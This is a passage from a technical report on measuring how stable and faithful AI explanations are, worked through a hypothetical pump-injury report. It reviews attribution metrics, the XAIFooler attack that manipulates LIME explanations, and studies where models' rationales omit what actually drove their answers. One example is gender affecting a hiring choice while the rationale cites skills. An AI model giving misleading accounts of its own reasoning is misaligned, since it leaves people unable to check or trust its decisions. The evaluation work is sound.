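LIME would seem nearly always unstable if measured only by Jaccard, but usually stable if measured only by RBO. The synonym column suggests that much of the apparent instability came from the edit itself, because a replaced word can't appear on the new list. The result for Kendall's tau is less informative because the formula printed in the paper counts the positions where the two lists have different words, whereas the usual tau counts pairs in reversed order. Under the printed formula, moving one word from the top to the bottom makes every position differ.

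Synonym weighting would suit the pump report, where "breathing" might become "respiration". But Burger, Walter and colleagues measured synonymy with word vectors, which can also rate unrelated words as partly similar. For a rare class with few key facts, a tester could list equivalent terms by hand.

### Allowing for the size of the edit

None of these measures accounts for how much the input changed. The **local Lipschitz ratio**, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. It takes the largest value among nearby inputs, so a high ratio does not show that ordinary edits change the explanation much.

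For text, the ratio depends on how the tester measures the edit. The two columns of scores for the pump report are 0.14 apart. If the embedding distance between the report and its paraphrase is 0.1, the ratio is 1.4. If the tester instead counts ten changed words, the ratio is 0.014. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use the ratio only to compare explanation methods. For text, such a comparison needs the same edits and the same distance measure throughout.

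They also proposed a version for data that cannot change in small steps, which searches only among real test cases close to the original. This avoids artificial edits but is poorly suited to a rare class, because a set of ten serious-injury reports may not contain two that are close enough to compare.

Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026), in *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, controlled the distance in another way. For each case in four tabular datasets, they used a tool called DiCE to generate plausible counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a case meant to receive a different prediction. They pooled the results from several random seeds, removed duplicates, kept the nearest few and measured how far each feature's SHAP score moved. In this report's terms, this tests responsiveness more than stability. A new prediction may need a new explanation, so a large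 shift is not in itself a fault.

They computed SHAP on the logit, the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$. This choice matters for leave-one-out too. Suppose removing a word lowers a very confident model's probability from 0.999 to 0.990. The word scores 0.009 in probability but 2.3 on the logit scale, slightly more than "breathing" gets in the original pump report. When a model is that confident, all the probability scores are close to zero, and rounding or noise may decide which word ranks first.

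### Comparing rationales

Rationales are harder to compare because the same reason can appear in completely different words. Take these three:

- "The patient stopped breathing after an overdose."
- "Too much morphine halted respiration."
- "The patient never stopped breathing after an overdose."

The first two explanations give the same reason but have no words in common, so their word overlap is 0. The first and third contradict each other but share seven of eight distinct words, an overlap of 0.88.

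Embedding similarity handles synonyms better but can miss a negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about funding for Fulbright scholars gave a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so the contradiction scored as more similar than the mild rewording. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compared a headline about obesity research with a paraphrase and a negation, and most of the embedding models failed to rate the paraphrase as much closer to the headline than the negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the problem to these models learning from the words that surround a word, which are nearly the same in "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". Extra training on negated examples helps, but a tester should try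 any embedding model on a few negated rationales before relying on it.

A better approach is to break each rationale into the facts it cites, the direction in which it says each fact pushes, and the rule that connects the facts to the label. Suppose the rationale after the paraphrase is "The overdose required naloxone to prevent lasting harm, although the patient recovered." The comparison would look like this:

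| Part | Original rationale | Rationale after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | Towards "serious injury" | Towards "serious injury" |
| Stopped breathing | Towards "serious injury" | Not cited |
| Naloxone | Not cited | Towards "serious injury" |
| Recovery | Not cited | Against "serious injury" |
| Rule | The event threatened life | The patient needed treatment to prevent permanent harm |

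The two rationales cite four distinct facts between them and share one, so the Jaccard overlap is 0.25. They agree on the direction of the shared fact but use different rules. Both rules are valid grounds for the label under the federal definition, so the change does not make the second rationale wrong, but a reviewer would check different evidence.

These three results should stay separate because they differ in seriousness. A rationale may drop a fact just to be brief, but brevity doesn't explain citing the same fact as evidence for the opposite conclusion. A change of rule can matter even when every fact stays the same, for instance if the new rule would give the next report a different label.

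To make the coding consistent, the tester can first list the facts in the original report and then mark which ones each rationale cites, with an extra row for invented facts. A language model can do the marking if a person checks a sample. Either way, the marking should be blind to which rationale came from the edited report. Coding some rationales twice shows how much of the measured change comes from inconsistent coding.

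### Measuring the noise floor

To measure the noise floor, the tester runs the model on the unedited report several times with the same settings and compares every pair of explanations. Five runs give ten pairs. The tester then runs the model on the edited report five times and compares each explanation with each of the original five, for 25 pairs. If the average Jaccard overlap is 0.80 among the originals and 0.67 between originals and edits, the edit accounts for a drop of 0.13, rather than the full 0.33 difference from a perfect match. The pairs share runs, as Hwang and colleagues point out, so the ten original pairs are not independent observations.

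Burger, Chen and Le applied this idea to LIME with an algorithm they call XAIFooler. It replaces words one at a time, keeps the label unchanged and searches for the replacements that most reduce the RBO between the explanations. They compared it with random replacements and with LIME's variation on unedited text. For film reviews, these shares of the top five words remained:

| Model | No edit | Random replacements | XAIFooler |
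|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 83% | 84% | 75% |
| BERT | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| RoBERTa | 82% | 78% | 72% |

The first column shows that 17% of DistilBERT's top words disappeared with no edit at all, so XAIFooler's edits don't account for all of the 25% lost after editing. Random replacements removed no more of that model's top words than LIME's own variation did, but they raised the top words' change in rank from 4.92 to 5.90. The number of samples LIME draws also affects its explanations. When Burger, Chen and Le varied it, the explanations for film reviews were on average only 71.5% similar to those at the default setting.

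Reducing the noise in an explanation does not necessarily make it more accurate. SHAP fills in hidden features with values from a set of background cases. Hwang and colleagues replaced random background cases with a few cluster averages, and the results varied much less between runs. But for a decision tree on credit data, the top three features differed substantially from the reference, computed with the full background, in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with random sampling.

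For rationales, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, provide a formal test. It has four steps:

1. Sample $k$ outputs for the original input and $k$ for the edited one.
2. Compute the similarities among the original outputs, and those between original and edited outputs.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are.
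4. Shuffle all $2k$ outputs into two random groups many times and repeat the calculation. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

The test needs enough runs to produce a small p-value. Three rationales from each version can be split into two equal groups in only 20 ways, so the p-value can hardly fall below 0.05. Five from each version allow 252 splits. The p-value doesn't measure how large the change is, so Rauba and colleagues also report the difference from step 3.

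They used embedding similarity in most of their experiments, and they note that the test detects only differences that the similarity measure picks up. With embeddings, the test could miss a reversal of the main fact in a rationale. However, the procedure works with any similarity measure, so a tester can use the overlap of cited facts and directions instead.

At temperature 0, the noise floor of leave-one-out should be close to zero, but a few repeats are still worth running to check this because a hosted model can give slightly different probabilities for the same input.

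### When the edit changes the answer

Some meaning-preserving edits will change the label as well as the explanation. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, using paraphrases that had passed two automatic meaning checks. The models always gave their most likely output, so sampling noise did not affect the results. Accuracy usually changed by 5 points or less, but in the worst case 47% of paraphrase sets received conflicting answers.

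If an edit changes the model's answer, the explanation should change too, so the tester should calculate each score twice, once on all cases and once on only the cases where the answer stayed the same. The first score shows how often a user would see a different reason. The second is better evidence about the explanation itself, but excluding cases changes the mix of cases, so the tester should also report how many were excluded.

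Leave-one-out normally scores words by their effect on the label the model has just given. If paraphrasing the pump report changes its label from "serious injury" to "malfunction", the old and new scores measure support for different labels and are not directly comparable. The tester can also compute the scores for "serious injury" on both versions to see whether the same words still support that label.

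### The Workday study

Zhang and colleagues at Workday ran the largest of these comparisons for text to find out whether explanations become more stable when a company replaces a small classifier with a large language model. The two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, are encoders, which read the whole text and output a probability for each label. The other four models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time, so the team took the label probabilities from their next-token predictions.

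The team used 200 texts from each of three datasets: short sentiment snippets, news items sorted into four topics, and full film reviews. Six types of edit at three strengths gave 18 versions of each text. With six models, this made 64,800 cases, but they all came from about 600 texts.

| Model | Top-word flip rate, all cases | Flip rate, label unchanged | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.616 |
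| RoBERTa | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.604 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.147 | 0.125 | 0.849 |
| Llama 8B | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.850 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.866 |
| Llama 70B | 0.083 | 0.075 | 0.894 |

The average flip rate was 0.470 for the encoders and 0.125 for the decoders. The gap remains when only cases with unchanged labels are counted, so label changes do not explain it. The encoders kept their labels in 99% to 100% of cases, slightly more often than the decoders, so a company that tested only the labels would have judged the encoders more robust.

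The gap between encoders and decoders came mainly from edits that damage the text, such as word deletion, with flip rates of 0.834 for encoders and 0.198 for decoders. The study found little difference between the two kinds of model for ordinary rewording.

The deletion figures are hard to interpret because the formula compares positions, and the paper describes no step that realigns words after a deletion or shuffle. Suppose the explanation is perfectly stable and its top word is the twentieth in the text. Averaged over deletions of 5%, 10% and 20% of the words, that word would lose its position about 84% of the time, almost exactly the rate for encoders. For the decoders to reach 0.198 under the same rule, their top word would usually have to be the first or second in the text.

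That is possible because ties go to the leftmost word. If a decoder's probability is so high that no single deletion changes it, all the words tie, the first is always ranked top, and the explanation looks stable even though it contains no information. The check on unchanged labels cannot detect this. Alternatively, the team's code may have matched words by identity despite the formula, in which case the gap under deletion is real. The decoders' flip rates were also at least 72% lower under character-level edits. These include swapping neighbouring letters, which leaves the words in place, so position matching is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Anyone repeating the study should match words by identity, count a deleted top word separately, and report the number of ties.

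Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size, because their smallest decoder has more than 50 times as many parameters as their largest encoder. The improvement from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters suggests that size matters, but that comparison includes only decoders. They also don't report results by class, and none of the three datasets has a rare class. The flip rate of 0.083 for Llama 70B therefore can't be used to predict how stable its explanations of serious injuries would be.

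### Similarity within a class

The same-label score from Sakib and colleagues at first looks well suited to comparing classes. This Explanation Stability Score (ESS) is the average cosine similarity of SHAP scores over all $N$ same-label pairs:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(i,j)} \cos(\phi_i, \phi_j)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the list of SHAP scores for input $i$. They tested three small models on two sets of film reviews, then replaced about 20% of the words with synonyms and calculated the score again. These are the results on the test sets:

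| Model | Short reviews: original / edited | Long reviews: original / edited |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.110 / 0.095 | 0.149 / 0.134 |
| RoBERTa | 0.200 / 0.179 | 0.189 / 0.170 |
| DistilBERT | 0.006 / 0.005 | 0.012 / 0.010 |

These scores are all low on a scale where 1 means identical, as expected when one reviewer praises the acting and another the plot. The scores fell after the edits, but ESS never compares a review's explanation with the explanation of its edited version. If an edit moved the top score from "breathing" to "hour" in every report, the explanations would still resemble one another, and ESS might not change. Noise from SHAP also affects the score, as Sakib and colleagues acknowledge.

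A varied class will get a low ESS even if every explanation is accurate and stable. Suppose the device queue contains 20 serious-injury reports, four each about overdoses, burns, falls, infections and electric shocks, and that explanations are identical within each kind of injury and have nothing in common across kinds. Each report then matches 3 of the other 19, so the ESS is 3/19, or 0.16. If half the malfunction reports are about flat batteries and half are about broken clips, their ESS is about 0.50 under the same assumption. The rare class appears about a third as stable only because its reports cover five kinds of event instead of two.

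In the paper's only comparison of classes, BERT's explanations varied more among positive reviews than among negative ones. Sakib and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of unreliable reasoning, but it could equally mean that people praise films in more varied terms than they criticise them. Comparing each review's explanation with that of its paraphrase, then averaging by class, would help distinguish these possibilities.

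A single ESS for the whole queue would have the opposite problem. Twenty serious-injury reports form 190 pairs. If the other 980 reports all had the same label, they would form 479,710 pairs, and the rare class would make up only 0.04% of the pairs being averaged.

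## Testing whether an explanation mentions the edit that changed the answer

A rationale can change completely after an edit and still leave out the reason for the new answer. Suppose a tester inserts "briefly" into the pump report's sentence "The patient stopped breathing", and the label changes from "serious injury" to "malfunction". The new rationale is "The pump delivered the morphine too fast." That was also true before the edit, so it cannot explain why the label changed. Researchers have developed several tests for this kind of omission.

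### The insertion test

The original version comes from Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. It has three steps:

1. Insert a word or short phrase into the input.
2. Run the model again, and continue only if the answer has changed.
3. Look for the inserted text in the new rationale. If none of it appears, count the rationale as unfaithful.

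In one example, the model had to judge how the statement "A tall person in a suit" related to a description of a musician in a black suit. It answered "neutral". When the statement became "A tall person in a blue suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", but the rationale was "A man is not a tall person."

Atanasova and colleagues found their inserts in two ways. One was to put a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. The other was to train a language model to write inserts that would produce a chosen label. They tested four versions of a small model, T5-base, on three datasets. The ranges below cover the four versions and combine both kinds of insert:

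| Task | Inputs with an answer-changing insert | Share of those with an unfaithful rationale | Unfaithful, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (e-SNLI) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Which sentence defies common sense? (ComVE) | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

The last column depends on how many inserts the tester tries, because each one gives an input another chance to fail. Atanasova and colleagues therefore warn against reading it as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. They also acknowledge that an insert might change the answer by shifting the model's focus to other words, in which case a rationale that cites those words could be accurate. They assume this is rare and leave it for others to investigate.

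Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the test as widely used and applies it to newer rationales.

### Comparing mentions with effects

A model that repeated its whole input as its rationale would score 0% unfaithful on the insertion test, because it would never omit an inserted word, but its rationale would not show which words mattered. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) pointed this out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and argued that a useful rationale must also leave out what did not matter. They further objected that the test counts only inserts that change the answer. It can therefore count an insert that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51%, but not one that moves it from 1% to 49%, although the second effect is far larger.

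Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) checks whether rationales mention inserts with large effects more often than inserts with small ones. It measures each effect by the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the edit, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Suppose inserting "briefly" changes the probabilities for the pump report as follows:

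| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Serious injury | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Malfunction | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| No device problem | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The changes add up to 1.08, so the TVD is 0.54. The CCT is the correlation, over many edits, between the TVD and whether the rationale mentions the insert:

$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\overline{\text{TVD}}_{\text{mentioned}} - \overline{\text{TVD}}_{\text{not mentioned}}}{\text{SD}(\text{TVD})}\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

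Here $m$ is the share of edits whose insert the rationale mentions, and SD is the standard deviation. The score is positive if mentioned inserts have larger effects on average, and close to zero if mentions are unrelated to effects.

The two tests can disagree sharply. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it wrote its rationale after its answer:

| Dataset | Unfaithful on the insertion test | CCT |
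|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA scores best on the insertion test and worst on the CCT. Siegel and colleagues suggest that its rationales were wordy and repeated much of the question, so the rationales mentioned most inserts whether or not they had any effect.

The CCT needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed the phi-CCT, which replaces the TVD with a record of whether the answer changed. Across the paper's experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, compared with 9% for the insertion test.

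### A hundred edits

Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions in the device queue, and 20 of them change the label. The rationales mention the inserted text in 12 of those 20 cases and in 24 of the other 80. Under the insertion test, the 8 rationales that omit the inserted text when the label changes are unfaithful, which is 40% of the 20.

The phi-CCT also uses the other 80 edits. Let $T$ be the share of answer-changing inserts that the rationales mention, $F$ the share of other inserts that they mention, and $k$ the number of answer-changing edits divided by the number of others. Then

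$$\phi = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(T-F)}{\sqrt{(Tk+F)\,((1-T)k+(1-F))}}$$

With $T = 0.6$, $F = 0.3$ and $k = 0.25$, the numerator is 0.15, the denominator is 0.6, and phi is 0.25. The rationales carry only a little information about which inserts mattered.

If the tester asks the same model for shorter or longer rationales, the scores might look like this:

| Rationale | Mentions among the 20 | Mentions among the 80 | Unfaithful on the insertion test | Phi |
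|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 6 | 4 | 70% | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | 12 | 24 | 40% | 0.25 |
| Detailed | 18 | 56 | 10% | 0.18 |
| Repeats the whole report | 20 | 80 | 0% | Undefined |

Long rationales score better on the insertion test and short ones score better on phi, so the two measures rank the first three rows in opposite orders. In the last row, the rationales mention every insert, so $T$ and $F$ are both 1 and phi is undefined (zero divided by zero). Such rationales don't show which inserts changed the answer.

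Phi also depends on the share of edits that change the answer. If $T$ and $F$ stay at 0.6 and 0.3 but only 1.4% of edits change the answer, phi falls from 0.25 to 0.08. A tester who compares phi between "serious injury" and "malfunction" could therefore find a difference that comes entirely from how often edits change each label.

Siegel and colleagues proposed a score, F-AUROC, to address both problems. The tester asks for rationales of several lengths and plots $T$ against $F$ for each. The plot also includes two trivial strategies, mentioning nothing (0, 0) and mentioning everything (1, 1). The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points, where 0.5 means that mentions are uninformative and 1 means that they perfectly separate edits that changed the answer from those that did not. The brief, ordinary and detailed rationales above together give about 0.71. The calculation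 does not use the proportion of answer-changing edits, and a model gets no advantage from being brief or wordy by default.

### Model size and length

The 2025 study tested 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets. Within families, larger models scored higher. Scores also rose with accuracy on the task, and F-AUROC was the metric most closely associated with accuracy.

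Rationale length strongly affected the correlational scores. Qwen 2.5 72B scored higher on both the CCT and the phi-CCT when the prompt asked for concise rationales than when it asked for comprehensive ones. The effect was strongest on ComVE, where only 1.4% of the inserts changed the model's answer, so unnecessary mentions lowered the scores far more than omissions did. Length also complicated comparisons between models with and without instruction tuning. Models without it imitated the human-written examples in their prompts, which were long for ECQA and short for the other two datasets. Compared with instruction-tuned models, they mentioned more inserts on ECQA and fewer on the other two, whether or not the inserts changed the answer. Testers comparing models should therefore report rationale length alongside these scores.

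The improvement with size may not carry over to harder cases. Siegel and colleagues note that common-sense tasks may have one natural way to reach the answer. A capable model that has learned to write convincing rationales would then describe its actual reasons by coincidence. In the device queue, the rationale could fail to match those reasons if, for example, the label depends on a hospital's reporting style but the rationale cites the patient's breathing.

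### What a mention leaves out

A rationale can mention an inserted word but misuse it. "The patient was briefly given naloxone" contains "briefly" but applies it to the wrong event. "The word 'briefly' makes no difference" would also pass a check that only looks for the word, even though inserting it changed the answer.

Conversely, exact matching would reject "The pause in breathing was short", which gives the right reason in other words. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 cases and found no such paraphrases, but their model was small and trained on human-written rationales. A language model could judge whether an explanation mentions the edit instead. Siegel and colleagues found early trials of this discouraging and thought it might introduce other errors. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), a manual check of 141 of the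 judge's decisions found 130 correct.

That study removed objects from photographs instead of inserting words. As a control, the image editor also processed some pictures with instructions to change nothing. When one model answered before giving its rationale, this control changed 3.6% of its answers, compared with 9.4% when the editor removed an object. Some answers therefore change because of the editing itself, and in those cases the rationale can hardly be faulted for not mentioning the object. A useful equivalent for the device queue would be to insert a word that adds no information, such as "also".

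Random inserts also seldom test the evidence that matters most. In one case from the 2025 study, changing "the building" to "the greyish building" changed a model's prediction from "neutral" (99.8%) to "entailment" (93.8%), and the rationale never mentioned the colour. This is a real failure, but a hospital is more concerned with breathing, treatment and outcome, which random adjectives and adverbs seldom relate to. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly criticises random insertions as often irrelevant or unlike natural text. Single inserts also miss evidence that duplicates what the text already says. If "unconscious" is added to a report that already says the patient stopped breathing, the probability may barely change, even if the model would have relied on either fact alone.

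Sun describes critics who raise the more basic objection that these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, since they do not examine the computation that produced the answer and the rationale.

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) checked seven faithfulness tests, including random insertion, on explanations known to be faithful or unfaithful. They edited the facts stored in a model, so that Rihanna was a researcher in one version and a lawyer in another. Both versions should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful for one version is unfaithful for the other. A good test should give a higher score to the explanation that matches the version being tested. All seven tests often did no better than chance. Tests with continuous scores did better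 than those with yes-or-no scores, which is a reason to keep the probabilities when they are available.

### Editing a whole concept

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) edits concepts instead of random words, where a concept is a piece of information such as a patient's age or symptoms. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose a woman over a man for a nursing job in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the applicants' genders, it chose the other applicant, now the woman, in 70%. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

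The method has four steps:

1. A language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question once for each change, either removing a concept or replacing its value.
2. The model under test answers the original and every rewritten version 50 times, with a rationale each time.
3. For each concept, the tester estimates how far the edits shift the distribution of answers (the causal effect), and how often the rationales present the concept as a reason (the explanation-implied effect).
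4. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities across the concepts in the question.

The causal effect of concept $C$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, over the $n$ rewritten versions:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x') \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x'$ is a version in which only $C$ has changed, and $Y$ is the answer. In the pump report, suppose that removing a whole finding lowers the probability of "serious injury" as much as removing its key word did in the leave-one-out table. If the other three labels count as one, the result might be:

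| Concept | Causal effect | Share of rationales that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped breathing | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Naloxone | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Overdose | 0.03 | 0.90 |
| Recovery | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The correlation is about 0.5, and the table also shows why it is not higher. The rationales nearly always mention the overdose, which barely affects the model's answer, and usually omit the naloxone, which does affect it.

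Four concepts are too few for a reliable correlation, so Matton and colleagues used a hierarchical Bayesian model. This estimates all the questions together and assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as symptoms, have effects of similar size across the dataset. They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets show 90% credible intervals:

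| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but individual cases show explanations leaving out information that affected the answer. In a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, at 0.32, yet none of its rationales mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.07 and 0.10. In a question about which of two men was incompetent, the GPT models declined to choose and said the question was ambiguous. They often did choose when the edit removed the fact that one man was rich and the other poor, so the mention of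 wealth had contributed to their caution.

Matton and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting model sometimes makes mistakes, and that their method can fail when concepts are correlated. For example, if an edit to the pump report removes the fact that the patient stopped breathing but keeps the naloxone, the antidote still implies that something was wrong. *LIBERTy* (2026) instead passes each change through a causal model of the case before producing the new text, so if the patient never stopped breathing, the nurse might not give naloxone either. This makes the report more coherent, but the measured effect includes these further changes, and a rationale may need to mention several facts to account for it.

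### How few answers change in a rare class

A random sample of 500 reports contains about ten serious-injury reports. If the tester makes one edit to each of these and 20% of the edits change the label, the insertion test has only two cases, so the measured rate of unfaithful explanations can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Collecting 20 label changes at that rate would take 100 edits, or ten per report. At the 1.4% rate from ComVE, it would take about 1,430 edits, or 143 per report.

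Even 20 answer changes leave a wide margin of error. If 8 of the 20 rationales are unfaithful, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%, assuming the edits are independent. But edits to the same report tend to give similar results, so with ten reports the effective sample size can never be much larger than ten. Siegel and colleagues accounted for this similarity by resampling whole examples instead of individual edits when they calculated their intervals.

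F-AUROC is also biased upward in small samples, because its boundary includes lucky results and leaves out unlucky ones. If rationales mention 30% of inserts at random, the true score is 0.5, but with only two answer changes and a single rationale length, the measured score would average about 0.57.

The insertion test examines the rationale for the new answer, so when an edit changes the model's answer from "serious injury" to "malfunction", the test evaluates a rationale for "malfunction". To test rationales for "serious injury" with this method, the tester has to edit reports from other classes until the model gives them that label. Those reports are plentiful, but the edited versions may not resemble reports of real injuries. The tester can instead remove evidence from real serious-injury reports and check whether the original rationale mentioned it.

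Measuring changes in probability also helps, because every edit then provides data, even if the label stays the same. The phi-CCT was a good substitute for the CCT with 20,000 edits per dataset, but it may not be with only ten reports. Matton and colleagues' pooling also makes better use of small samples, but it could mislead here. If treatment details matter a lot for "serious injury" and hardly at all for the other labels, pooling across the whole queue will pull their estimated effect in the rare class towards zero. A tester who pools should therefore also fit the rare class separately, even though the intervals will be wider.

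## Testing whether an explanation predicts answers on edited cases

An accurate explanation should help a reader guess how the model will answer similar cases. **Simulatability** is how much it helps a person or another model do this. The rationale for the pump report cites an overdose and stopped breathing, so a reader might guess that the model would drop the label "serious injury" if the patient had kept breathing. If the model keeps the label because of the naloxone, the rationale has misled the reader. Unlike the insertion test, simulatability does not depend on finding a particular word in the rationale. A rationale that repeats the whole report does not improve the reader's guesses, because the reader has already seen the report.

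### Scoring the gain

The test has five steps:

1. The model labels the original report and explains its answer.
2. The tester edits the report or finds a similar one.
3. A predictor, who may be a person or another language model, sees both reports and the model's first answer, and guesses the model's answer to the second report.
4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation in view.
5. The model labels the second report, and the tester scores both guesses against that label.

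The tester scores the predictor's guesses against the model's answers, even when those answers are wrong, because correctly predicting a mistake also shows that the predictor understands the model.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a score called Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

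Suppose a predictor guesses 70 of 100 answers correctly without the explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.30. A predictor who goes from 90 to 93 also gets 0.30, although the explanations added only three correct guesses. A score of 1 means the explanations made every guess correct, 0 means they made no difference overall, and a negative score means they made the predictor less accurate.

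### Results for 18 models

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models on seven datasets, with 1,000 pairs of cases from each. Six datasets were tables about subjects such as heart disease, income and staff leaving a company. Templates turned the table rows into short text descriptions, which were far more regular than an incident report. The seventh dataset contained dilemmas about self-driving cars.

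For the tabular data, the researchers paired each case with a real one that differed in at most two features. Using real cases avoids impossible combinations of features. When they tried Matton and colleagues' method, which changes one concept at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later.

Five language models acted as predictors. These are their average results for some of the models:

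| Model explained | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% |

All 18 models had a positive NSG. NSG rose with model size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

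Some of the gain came from reducing the predictors' tendency to expect a change when the answer stayed the same. In these cases, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. Any sensible text in favour of the original answer might have had a similar effect, whether or not it described the model's reasons.

To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations gave a higher NSG in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations, so explanations from models with no access to the original model's reasoning provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The shared part may still be faithful, since different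 models may rely on the same evidence, but a high NSG alone is weak evidence that a model has special knowledge of itself.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Sonnet's listed low salary, junior position, age and education. In the paired case, the employee had more education and had been at the company longer. All five predictors correctly predicted the model's answer on the paired case when given its own explanation, and all five were wrong when given the other model's.

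About 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, for example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions worse on these dilemmas, with an NSG of −30%.

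Random variation in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78%, compared with the measured 36%. Results were also much weaker on written questions about social stereotypes, where a language model had generated the edits: Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. The results from tables may therefore overstate how well explanations would predict answers on a queue of free-text reports.

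### People as predictors

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both people and language models as predictors. They used edited versions of yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer. Language models wrote some of the new versions freely. Other edits followed rules from pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. These edits replaced a key term, changed a quantifier such as "all" to "some", added background facts or reversed an assumption.

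The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers correctly 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. That rise may partly come from seeing the question a second time. Still, confidence that grows faster than accuracy is a concern for a hospital that shows rationales to its staff.

The participants' accuracy rose by about 4 points on the rule-based edits but did not rise on the freely written ones. When a rule changed only a quantifier, they were already right 82% of the time, because guessing that the answer would stay the same usually worked. When a rule reversed an assumption, they were right only 36% of the time, and the explanation often did not cover the new condition. A tester who used only one kind of edit could therefore conclude that explanations help or that they are useless, depending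 on the kind chosen.

Explanations improved language models' predictions much more than people's. Accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker of two models and 15 for the stronger. These models could decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often. The language model's guesses matched people's on only about 60% of the questions that both answered. Language models are convenient predictors, but their gains can't be used to estimate how much an explanation will help a nurse.

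### Rationales and attributions compared

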